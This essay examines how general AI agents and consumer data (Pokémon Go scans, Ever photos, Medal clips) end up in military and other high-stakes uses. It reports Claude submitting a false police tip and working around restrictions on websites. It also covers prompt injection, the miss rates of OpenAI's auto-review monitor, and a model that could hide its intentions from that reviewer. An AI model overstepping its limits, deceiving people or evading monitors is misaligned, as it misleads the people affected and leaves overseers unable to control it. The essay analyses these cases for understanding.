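An agent that can shop online can read a page, fill in fields, press buttons and recover when a page fails to load. Clerks use much the same skills to process benefit claims, and administrators use them to reset employees' passwords. A terminal has even wider uses. The commands that sort holiday photographs into folders can also move a hospital's backup files, and anyone who maintains or attacks a server is likely to use a terminal.

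An agent's login determines which systems it can reach. Filling in a form takes the same skill in a shop as in a payroll department, so a company that wants an agent for payroll only has to give an existing model an account.

Developers market the same agents for personal errands and professional work. OpenAI's examples for Dots include travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. ChatGPT agent's launch post suggested that it could buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, and also reported tests on the financial models that junior investment bankers build and on finding water wells for a hydrogen plant.

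In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees describes letting his Dot, a personal agent, use his Mac. He also wanted it to update scripts on another Mac that he runs as a server, but the Dot could connect to only one Mac at a time, and he had to authorise each from the machine itself. He noted that Meta's Muse can join a private network through a service called Tailscale, which would remove this obstacle. That is convenient for someone with a few computers at home, but companies also use private networks to reach their internal systems.

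Direct access to files can improve a model's performance without any new training, as one of OpenAI's tests shows. The test, SpreadsheetBench, has 912 questions about editing realistic spreadsheets. ChatGPT agent scored 35.3% in the standard setup and 45.5% when OpenAI let it edit the spreadsheet files directly. People score 71.3%.

This generality has limits. Being able to use a browser doesn't mean a model knows the rules for benefit claims, and some industrial and medical equipment has no interface that an office agent could use. Owners can also refuse access. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that some retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms.

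### How a harmless sentence reached the police

If a chatbot can only talk, its mistakes cause harm outside the conversation only when a person acts on them. An agent can cause harm directly because it takes actions itself. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that the new tools and wider audience raised the product's "overall risk profile". One danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to mislead an agent that reads it. A chatbot that follows those instructions may give a bad answer, but an agent might send private data to the attacker.

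At launch, OpenAI also began treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its safety rules. It turned on its strongest safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Subscribers could use the model by choosing a new menu option in ChatGPT.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that Anthropic had not intended. In some cases it submitted forms, and in others it got past technical restrictions or reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US.

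In one automated test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, with a tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

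Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

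On the police site, the model's sentences became a false witness statement in a murder case, which might waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. If the model had written them in a chat window, they would have been fiction that the user could delete. The model needed no special knowledge of policing to file the statement, only a browser and a public form.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police site marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the centre that vets such information. The police found no sign of a breach of their systems, but they objected that Anthropic had not discovered the submission until September 28 and had not told them until October 7 (October 8, according to Anthropic's report). They called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's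 Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. It attributed most of the cases to persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

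That assessment is reasonable for the single false tip, which did little harm. The delay is more worrying, because by Christiano's definition slow correction raises the stakes. Anthropic took 72 days to notice this submission, and an automated process can produce many false tips in that time.

These cases happened in tests and internal use, so they don't show how often consumer agents misbehave. Dots and ChatGPT agent have confirmation steps that an automated test may lack.

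### Can permissions keep an agent to small actions?

Because every action passes through software outside the model, developers can restrict an agent without making the model less capable. An agent that can read a calendar but not change it cannot cancel a meeting, even if it misunderstands the request. If such restrictions worked reliably, a general model in a low-stakes product would be much less of a concern.

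Purchases have some of the tightest controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for US subscribers on its Pro plan. It gives a Dot a payment token instead of the user's card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves each purchase with a check such as Face ID (Steele and Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

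A spending limit could contain the damage further. An agent limited to $50 a week can waste little more than $200 in a month. But the limit would not have stopped the false tip, because submitting the form was free. Nor would it stop a message to the wrong person, which can do more harm than a wasted $50.

Other permissions tend to accumulate. Voorhees's Dot began with access only to its own computer and asked for each further tool when a task required it. He found the requests natural and not annoying. Asking this way is good design, and each request may be reasonable, but after some months the agent may have access to a person's email, files, calendar and work systems at once. OpenAI also allows only one Dot per user, so people cannot split their private and work accounts between two Dots.

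Businesses can set stricter limits on agents. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced Presence, a service for companies. Each of its agents starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems or supporting insurance claims. The agent receives only the information and system access that the job needs, and the company decides when the agent must ask for approval. If companies follow this design, an insurer's agent may have narrower permissions than a holiday-planning agent on someone's phone.

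Confirmation requests depend on users reading them and judging the risks well. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude that worked in the Chrome browser and asked for permission before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the security risks.

Evidence from OpenAI's staff supports him. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) examines how people at the company used Codex. The tool normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs approval for anything outside it. Frequent approval requests frustrated people. Some switched the restrictions off, some approved commands they did not fully understand, and a sizeable minority had given standing permissions that were far too broad.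 These employees probably understand the risks better than most consumers do.

OpenAI responded by having a second agent review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person making the same decisions would have approved about a hundred requests for each one they refused, which helps explain why people stop reading them.

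Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial examples of dangerous actions to find out what it misses. It blocked 90.3% of the examples where an overeager agent moved data without permission, weakened security or did something irreversible. It blocked 99.3% of the examples of three types of prompt injection, and 90.2% of a wider set that included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the misses in the wider set too minor to matter.

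If all seven refusals in the sample were right and the reviewer caught nine in ten of the risky requests it saw, it would have let through roughly 80 risky actions per million. That may be acceptable if each one takes an hour to repair, but not if one of them could delete patient records, so a safeguard that is good enough for low-stakes work can be inadequate for high-stakes work.

The estimate also excludes anything the reviewer doesn't see. The reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and a model that hid its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. Trębacz and colleagues say the system provides no guarantees and needs to be combined with other kinds of monitoring.

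OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Dots, in which users can set their own rules and a separate check takes place before a Dot acts. Anthropic built software that, in the company's own test, blocked all the cases in its October report. That result is weak evidence that the software would block new cases. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Bot Mutiny also quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

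The limits may loosen. Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants Dots to have more control over purchases, and Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents will one day have the same permissions as employees. An agent that asks for confirmation less often is more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to remove confirmations as soon as mistakes seem rare. They will judge that mostly from shopping, scheduling and coding, where mistakes may go unnoticed and so seem rarer than they are.

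## Where have photos, scans and clips from consumer apps ended up?

Outsiders can rarely trace a chatbot conversation from the user to a finished model, but they can trace pictures and video more easily in three cases. Players of Pokémon Go scanned public places, users of the photo app Ever stored family pictures in it, and gamers upload clips of their play to a service called Medal. The companies have confirmed that they trained models on this material and have offered those models for work far removed from the original apps.

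### Pokémon Go's scans of public places

Pokémon Go, which the US company Niantic released in 2016, shows virtual creatures in a player's real surroundings through a phone camera. In 2021 Niantic began rewarding players for scanning real places, Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*. Players who opted in filmed a landmark while walking around it, then uploaded the video. According to Pokémon GO Hub's *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, the reward was an item called a Poffin, which was worth the walk, and Niantic banned players from earning it by filming the ground.

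By November 2024 Niantic had scans of 10 million places and was receiving about a million more scans a week, each containing hundreds of images, according to *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024), a post on the company's plans. An editor's note in the post stressed that scanning was optional and that merely playing the game did not train a model. Some scans came from Ingress, another Niantic game, according to *Niantic's new AI model may have been built by unaware Pokémon Go* (Carter, 2024), and some from the company's scanning app, Scaniverse.

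NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026) puts the Pokémon Go total at nearly 30 billion scans, while Gioino's *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (2026) puts it at 30 billion images. The figure must refer to images, because at a million scans a week, players would have needed more than 570 years to make 30 billion scans. If each scan holds 300 images, players could have produced 30 billion images from 100 million scans, which would take about two years at that rate.

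### How a camera can replace GPS

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals. Tall buildings block or reflect these signals, and an enemy can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Visual positioning needs only a camera and a record of what the place looks like.

To make that record, software looks for the same details, such as the corner of a window, in pictures taken from different spots, and works out where each detail lies in three dimensions. When a robot later takes a new picture, the software finds some of those details in it. Each match pairs a known point in the world, Xᵢ, with a spot in the picture, uᵢ. The software then searches for the camera direction R and position t that minimise

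Σᵢ ‖ uᵢ − P(R Xᵢ + t) ‖²

where P is the rule by which a lens projects a point onto a flat picture. In plain terms, it asks where the camera must have been for the window corners to appear where they do. There are six unknowns, three for position and three for direction. Each match supplies two equations, so a handful of matches is enough and hundreds allow the software to throw out the wrong ones.

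Niantic also trained small neural networks that store a place in their weights instead of as a list of points. By late 2024 it had trained more than 50 million of them, with an average of about 3 million weights each. Brachmann and Prisacariu put the accuracy at a few centimetres, but each network covers only its own location, and only from the angles people filmed. If every player filmed only the front of a church, the network cannot place a camera behind the church.

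The large geospatial model that Niantic announced in that post was meant to get round this. A single model trained on thousands of churches could predict what the back of an unfamiliar one looks like. That ability matters much more to an army than the scans themselves. Precise maps of the statues and shopfronts that players filmed in peaceful towns are of little use on a battlefield, but a model that learned from those scans how to work out a camera's position might work in places no player ever visited. Brian McClendon, chief technology officer of Niantic's successor company, described a similar strategy to Gioino. He said the company trains on a few places with very good data so that it can later interpret poorer data from everywhere else.

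### From pizza deliveries to a defence contractor

Scopely, a Saudi-backed company, bought Niantic's games for $3.5 billion in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones*. The scans and the positioning technology went to a new company, Niantic Spatial. Niantic Spatial says that the game no longer sends it data and that scanning ended as part of the move to Scopely, according to *Pokémon Go Scans May Have Been Used to Train US Military Drones* (Midlane, 2026). Pokémon GO Hub believed the data transfers were continuing, based on an interview given after the sale. Both accounts could be accurate if the transfers stopped some time after that interview.

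Coco Robotics, a Niantic Spatial customer, runs about 1,000 food delivery robots in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. GPS often fails among high-rises. Gioino writes that the robots are getting the new model, but Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, called the work "very early" and said the companies were still figuring out how to add it to the robots' existing navigation. He worries about robots waiting at the wrong door, so this use is still fairly low-stakes, although a robot on a pavement can also hit someone.

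The other partner is Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, a US company with defence and intelligence customers. ISS Tracker's *Vantor partners with Niantic Spatial on GPS-free navigation for defense market* describes the aim as navigation for military platforms. According to the joint announcement by Vantor (2025) and Niantic Spatial on December 16, Vantor's Raptor software compares a drone's camera feed with Vantor's own 3D terrain data, made from satellite images. Niantic Spatial's model positions people and vehicles on the ground. Both systems use the same coordinates, so people on the ground and drones overhead can share exact locations.

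Many headlines missed this division of labour. Under the announced design, a drone would find its position from Vantor's data, not from anything derived from the game. But the game could still be closely connected to a weapon, since a soldier located by Niantic Spatial's model could pass a target's position to an armed drone. Niantic Spatial also directly offers positioning for drones in its *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations*.

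The partnership drew little public attention until June 2026, when the Dutch newspaper Trouw connected it to the players' scans. Vantor told Trouw that it would not use data from the game but, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial said that the scans had been used to train an "early version" of the model. Both companies told Taylor that no scans from the game went to Vantor, but that the scans were used to train Niantic's foundation models, the general models it builds its products on. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku much the same, and elsewhere called the scans "one component" of its training data.

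These statements are consistent, because a company can supply a model without supplying the pictures that trained it. Niantic Spatial has confirmed that it built its first positioning system from scans taken in games, and says that the current model learns increasingly from business customers' data. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the current model's skill still comes from the players. Trouw put the question to Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, who gave an expert judgement rather than a measurement. According to NL Times, he said that without the scans the system "would never have progressed so quickly", but also called the players' contribution indirect and perhaps minimal.

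There is no public evidence that the model has been used in a fielded weapon. Vantor and Niantic Spatial planned field tests for early 2026. According to a Niantic Spatial post cited by The Decoder, errors fell by up to 70% in early tests, and accuracy reached about 1.5 metres. In June both companies still described the partnership as at an early stage. Vantor also won a US Army contract worth up to $217 million in February 2026, but that contract is for terrain for training simulations, and nothing published connects it with the scans.

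Niantic Spatial has since continued to seek military buyers. Its products have "Awardable" status on several US government marketplaces. This status makes them easier for agencies to buy, but it is not a contract. Before the Vantor agreement, a Niantic executive told an audience that "adding amplitude to war" would obviously be an issue, according to 404 Media.

### Ever's family albums

The company behind Ever, a photo storage app launched in 2013, later moved into security products itself. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, told NBC News that he and his colleagues had realised around the end of 2016 that a free app with a few paid extras "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business". They turned to face recognition and, after announcing the change, raised $16 million, more than half of all the investment the company had received by 2019 (Solon and Farivar, 2019, *Ever, the photo storage app,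 has a side business*).

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the model until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. This requires many pictures of each person at different ages, in different light and from different angles, which a family album contains. In February 2017 the photo app Ever added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by face and let users tag people by name. The company's system learned from the matches each time the app grouped photos of the same person.

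According to a US Federal Trade Commission complaint, between September 2017 and August 2019 the app's owner, Everalbum, took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public collections to make four training datasets. It used technology developed from one of these datasets in both Friends and the face recognition it sold to businesses as Ever AI. Everalbum did not share users' photos with those businesses.

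Ever AI advertised a collection of 13 billion photos and videos from users in 95 countries. It told potential military clients that its product could "enhance surveillance capabilities" and offered police forces a way to identify faces in body-camera recordings. When Solon and Farivar published their investigation in May 2019, Ever AI had no police, military or security agency customers and had sold only to private companies, including the maker of Pepper, a customer service robot.

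Most of the seven users NBC News interviewed did not know that their photos trained a commercial product. The privacy policy had disclosed it in one line, saying that files "may be used to help improve and train our products". A week after NBC News first contacted the company, it added a sentence about face recognition for business customers. Aley said other news stories had prompted the change. The company then added a pop-up that let users refuse face recognition. Neither the new sentence nor the pop-up mentioned police or military buyers.

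The FTC alleged that Everalbum had also misled users by claiming, from July 2018, that it applied face recognition only if they switched it on. The feature was on for everyone outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union, and those users could not switch it off until April 2019. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them.

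Everalbum agreed to a settlement in January 2021, and the FTC (2021) made it final that May. The company had to delete the photos of users who had left, the embeddings of those who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The app had closed in August 2020, according to The Register's *Privacy pilfering project punished by FTC purge penalty* (2021).

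In May 2020, eight months before the settlement, the US Air Force awarded a contract to Everalbum's face recognition arm, which Everalbum had renamed Paravision. Paravision (2022) describes the task as controlling who can enter the buildings and log in to the systems of Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. The stakes are lower than in picking targets, but they are still high because an error could let an intruder into an important system.

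Paravision hasn't disclosed which model it delivered or what data that model was trained on. When it won the contract, no order yet required it to delete the models built on Ever's photos, so it could have used one of them or a later model derived from them. The last of the four links is therefore plausible but not proven.

In January 2022, about eight months after the deletion order, the US standards agency NIST ranked Paravision first in a test of finding a person in a large collection of faces. If the company had obeyed the order, its models were no longer built directly from the photos of Ever's users, and it evidently no longer needed them. But those photos had already helped it attract investors, gain experience and win early customers, and the order did not take away those advantages.

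### Medal's game clips

Medal lets gamers record, edit and share moments from their play. It has more than 17 million monthly users, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), and expects them to upload three billion clips a year. Medal co-founder Pim de Witte also runs its sister company General Intuition, which uses the clips to train models that perceive and move.

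The clips are valuable because they come with a record of what the player did. If a video shows a car swerving left, a viewer can't be sure whether the driver steered or the car skidded. A model that also has the driver's action can learn by imitation. In the simplest version, called behaviour cloning, the model sees the frames o up to moment t and assigns a probability π to every possible action. Training then reduces

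L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is what the player actually did. If the player turned left and the model had given that a probability of 10%, this moment adds about 2.3 to the total. At 90% it would add only 0.1. Over enough clips, the model comes to act much as a player would in the same situation.

Medal and the trade press describe these records differently. In *Medal x General Intuition*, Medal tells its users that it stores descriptions such as "Player moved forward" and "not raw key presses". According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), the labels record exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal may convert one into the other, but users can't tell from these two accounts how much detail it keeps.

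General Intuition's main evidence that game skills carry over to the real world comes from a four-legged robot. According to i-SCOOP, the model that played Fortnite on a monitor also steered the robot around the company's office, after training on only eight minutes of real robot data collected in the street. The robot had a single front camera, and Silicon Canals reports that people walked past and put new objects in its way. It occasionally clipped a chair leg or bin.

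The result suggests that the model learned something general about moving through space, as with the puzzle that prepared an agent for a simulated laboratory. But without success rates, the demonstration can't show how much the clips contributed. To find out, General Intuition would have to give the same eight minutes to a model that had never seen a game and compare the two robots. The company's best-known public demo, MIRA, generates a playable version of Rocket League as people play it. It doesn't provide evidence about the clips either, because it learned from 10,000 hours of matches between bots, not from Medal's users.

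De Witte argues that games are especially good sources of rare events. He says that on any given day, more simulator accidents appear on Medal than real ones happen across the whole of the US (quoted by Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*). Real crashes are indeed scarce and terrible to collect. But players drive differently because they cannot be hurt, and a model that imitates them may learn their recklessness as well as their reactions. General Intuition would need to filter out the reckless driving or correct for it with real driving data.

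General Intuition has also tried the model on drones. De Witte says it works on anything a person can control with a game controller or a keyboard and mouse, and he wants other firms to build on it, for instance to make self-driving cars. He welcomes its use in search and rescue but rules out agents that harm people, because he thinks autonomous weapons would lead other countries to escalate. As of late September 2026, the company was starting to make its models available and had a waiting list for partners. Its reported customers work in gaming, simulation and robotics, and none named so far is a rescue service. One proposed use is to send four-legged robots into hazardous places.

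### What the three cases have in common

The table puts each case through the four links, on the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Link | Pokémon Go | Ever | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use left data behind | Yes, about 30 billion images | Yes, billions of photos and videos | Yes, billions of clips |
| Developer trained a model on it | Yes, confirmed by Niantic Spatial | Yes, confirmed by Aley | Yes, confirmed by Medal |
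| Model improved | Very likely, since scans built the first version | Likely, but no published comparison | Suggested by a robot demonstration |
| Model entered a high-stakes setting | Not shown; military system in development | Possibly, in Air Force access control | Not yet |

The second link is hard to check for chatbots, but it is the best supported one here. These companies had a reason to talk about their data, because its size was their main selling point to investors and customers. There is less evidence about end use, because buyers such as armed forces say little about what they use.

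Users had very different amounts of control. Pokémon Go players chose to make every scan, Medal's users can opt out in the settings, and for a time most Ever users had no choice. But the Pokémon Go players could not have taken a military use into account when they started scanning in 2021, because Niantic Spatial announced its agreement with Vantor more than four years later. Medal is more open about its plans than Ever was. It tells users that their split-second decisions can help make driving safer. It also promises that opting out "will remove all of your past data", but doesn't explain what happens to models already trained on their clips.

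Some of this data would be harder for a rival to replace than the rest. Niantic's scans show places that cars cannot reach, unlike pictures taken for online street maps. Medal reportedly turned down $500 million from OpenAI for its data (Dina, 2026, *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*). But Nvidia and several universities, which had no players of their own, built the game-playing model *NitroGen* using software that extracts players' actions from public videos. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. Medal has hundreds of millions of hours, so its advantage is mostly scale, and nobody has shown how much the extra hours are worth.

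In each case, a business change led to the new use of the data, though the change was not always a sale. Ever added a product line, Medal's owners founded a sister company, and Niantic sold Pokémon Go to Scopely but kept the scans. The sale also removed players' most obvious way to object. Complaining to Scopely or quitting the game has no effect on Niantic Spatial, which already has the images and no longer depends on players for its income.

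All three companies can also keep a promise not to hand over users' files while selling technology developed from them. Ever's business customers never received a family photo, and Vantor has received no scans. The seller's policy limits what buyers can do with the technology, and that policy can change with the business. General Intuition's refusal to build weapons is clearer than anything Niantic said about war before 2025, but it too depends on who runs the company and how closely they watch what their customers build.

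## How did general assistants reach hospitals and armed forces?

Consumer apps supplied photos, scans and game clips as training data. Developers of general assistants can also reuse the model itself, offering a hospital or an army much the same model that answers homework questions. Contracts, court records and company announcements document many cases of this reuse. There is much less evidence that consumers' use improved the models beforehand.

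### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited weapons development and "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The rewritten policy still barred users from harming others or developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember, especially now that everyday users around the world could build their own versions of ChatGPT, so the product's popularity with civilians was part of the stated reason for dropping the explicit military ban. The company later added that it wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

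The Intercept pointed out that ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile, but it could write code and process procurement orders for people who do. Some US military staff already seemed to be using custom versions for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve weapons. OpenAI had removed a rule that it had earlier declined to say it would enforce, but had not given the model any new abilities.

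In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four developers. OpenAI's came in June and was worth up to $200 million, according to Chomsky in *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI followed in July, each with the same limit. The Pentagon was buying access to models that consumers, businesses and investors had mostly paid for. Even the full $200 million would have been only 2.6% of the estimated $7.8 billion that consumers paid OpenAI that year.

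### A familiar chatbot for three million staff

In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. The department counted a million users within two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than two million people used the site in a single week in September 2026.

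DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explaining in June why staff had taken up AI so quickly. Only 80,000 had used it at work in December, partly because the rules were unclear and nobody knew where to find it. Six months later the figure was 1.5 million. Michael said it was enough to put the tools in front of people, because "these people were also in their private lives using it". He was praising his own programme, and clearer rules must have helped, but his account is direct testimony that consumer products had prepared the users.

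ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that ChatGPT Mil "brings a familiar commercial experience" to the site. Users get chats, files, projects and custom GPTs, much as they would in the consumer version.

The main changes were to where the product runs and how its data is handled. OpenAI announced the product on February 9, and work began that month on a version that could handle controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material that is not secret, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It runs in an approved government cloud, and OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) not to use the department's data to train its public or commercial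 models. Consumers' chats, however, can help train a model that soldiers use.

Much of the military's work on GenAI.mil is low-stakes, such as filling in travel forms and writing job descriptions. Michael's example of a bigger time saving was a report to Congress that took five hours to draft instead of 200. He expected the simple uses to "grow to more exquisite use cases" as staff gained experience. By June, staff had built more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks.

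### What Anthropic changed for defence customers

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes the differences between the commercial and government products in unusual detail.

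Anthropic trains commercial Claude to follow people's values and intentions, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

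A problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, shows why a developer might loosen its safeguards for government users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. A question about a dangerous germ may be routine for an epidemiologist, even if it could be a warning sign from a stranger. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

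Mistakes take longer to correct in the government version. When ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025, OpenAI could read the complaints and change the model's instructions the same night. Once Claude Gov is in place, Anthropic cannot read the prompts or alter the model. To improve it, the company has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it. This testing is a safeguard, and the Pentagon can always stop using a model that misbehaves. But by Christiano's definition, government use is still higher-stakes, because it raises both the worst loss from a single decision and the number of decisions the system may make before the developer can retrain it.

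### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, as part of his argument, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law had not foreseen, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented the limits as based on knowledge of "how these particular models behave", and he offered to help the Pentagon change supplier if it disagreed.

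For the Pentagon, the issue was who decides how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed, at a December meeting, that officials call the company for permission if they needed an exception. Anthropic meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation might see it as giving a supplier the final say.

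Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Shortly before it passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

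Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it challenged the risk label in two courts because the Pentagon had applied it under two different laws. The two cases have had different results. On August 27 the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, but Judge Rita Lin found that the company had no access to deployed models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

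On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other label, by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that relying on Claude was a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's opinions, and that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

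This second label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably grant one. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal in the California case.

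The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the model was part of so many systems that the removal needed until about the start of October, according to a BBC report summarised by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's limits ended up restricting only Anthropic, because the Pentagon could buy a general model from another company.

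### Claude, Maven and the war with Iran

One system that contained Claude was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. 정 reports that Claude sorted and analysed information there. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order, when the phase-out had barely begun. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported during the fighting that the military was using Claude in the conflict.

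Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although the average does not measure how long anyone had spent checking each target beforehand. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

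Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. Anthropic, which knows the most about Claude's weaknesses, therefore could not check whether one of them had contributed to the strike.

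Michael said in the same month that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike a target people have already chosen, based on factors such as the weather and the position of friendly forces. If that is right, Claude did not select the school. But the timing of an attack is also high-stakes, because it can determine who is inside a building. An assistant that summarises an old record quickly and fluently might also make the record look more current than it is. It is not known whether anything like this happened at Minab.

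According to public evidence, a version of a general assistant was part of a system that the US military used to plan attacks in a war, so the fourth link holds. Nobody has shown publicly whether Claude contributed to the error that killed the children.

### Did consumers help to build the military's models?

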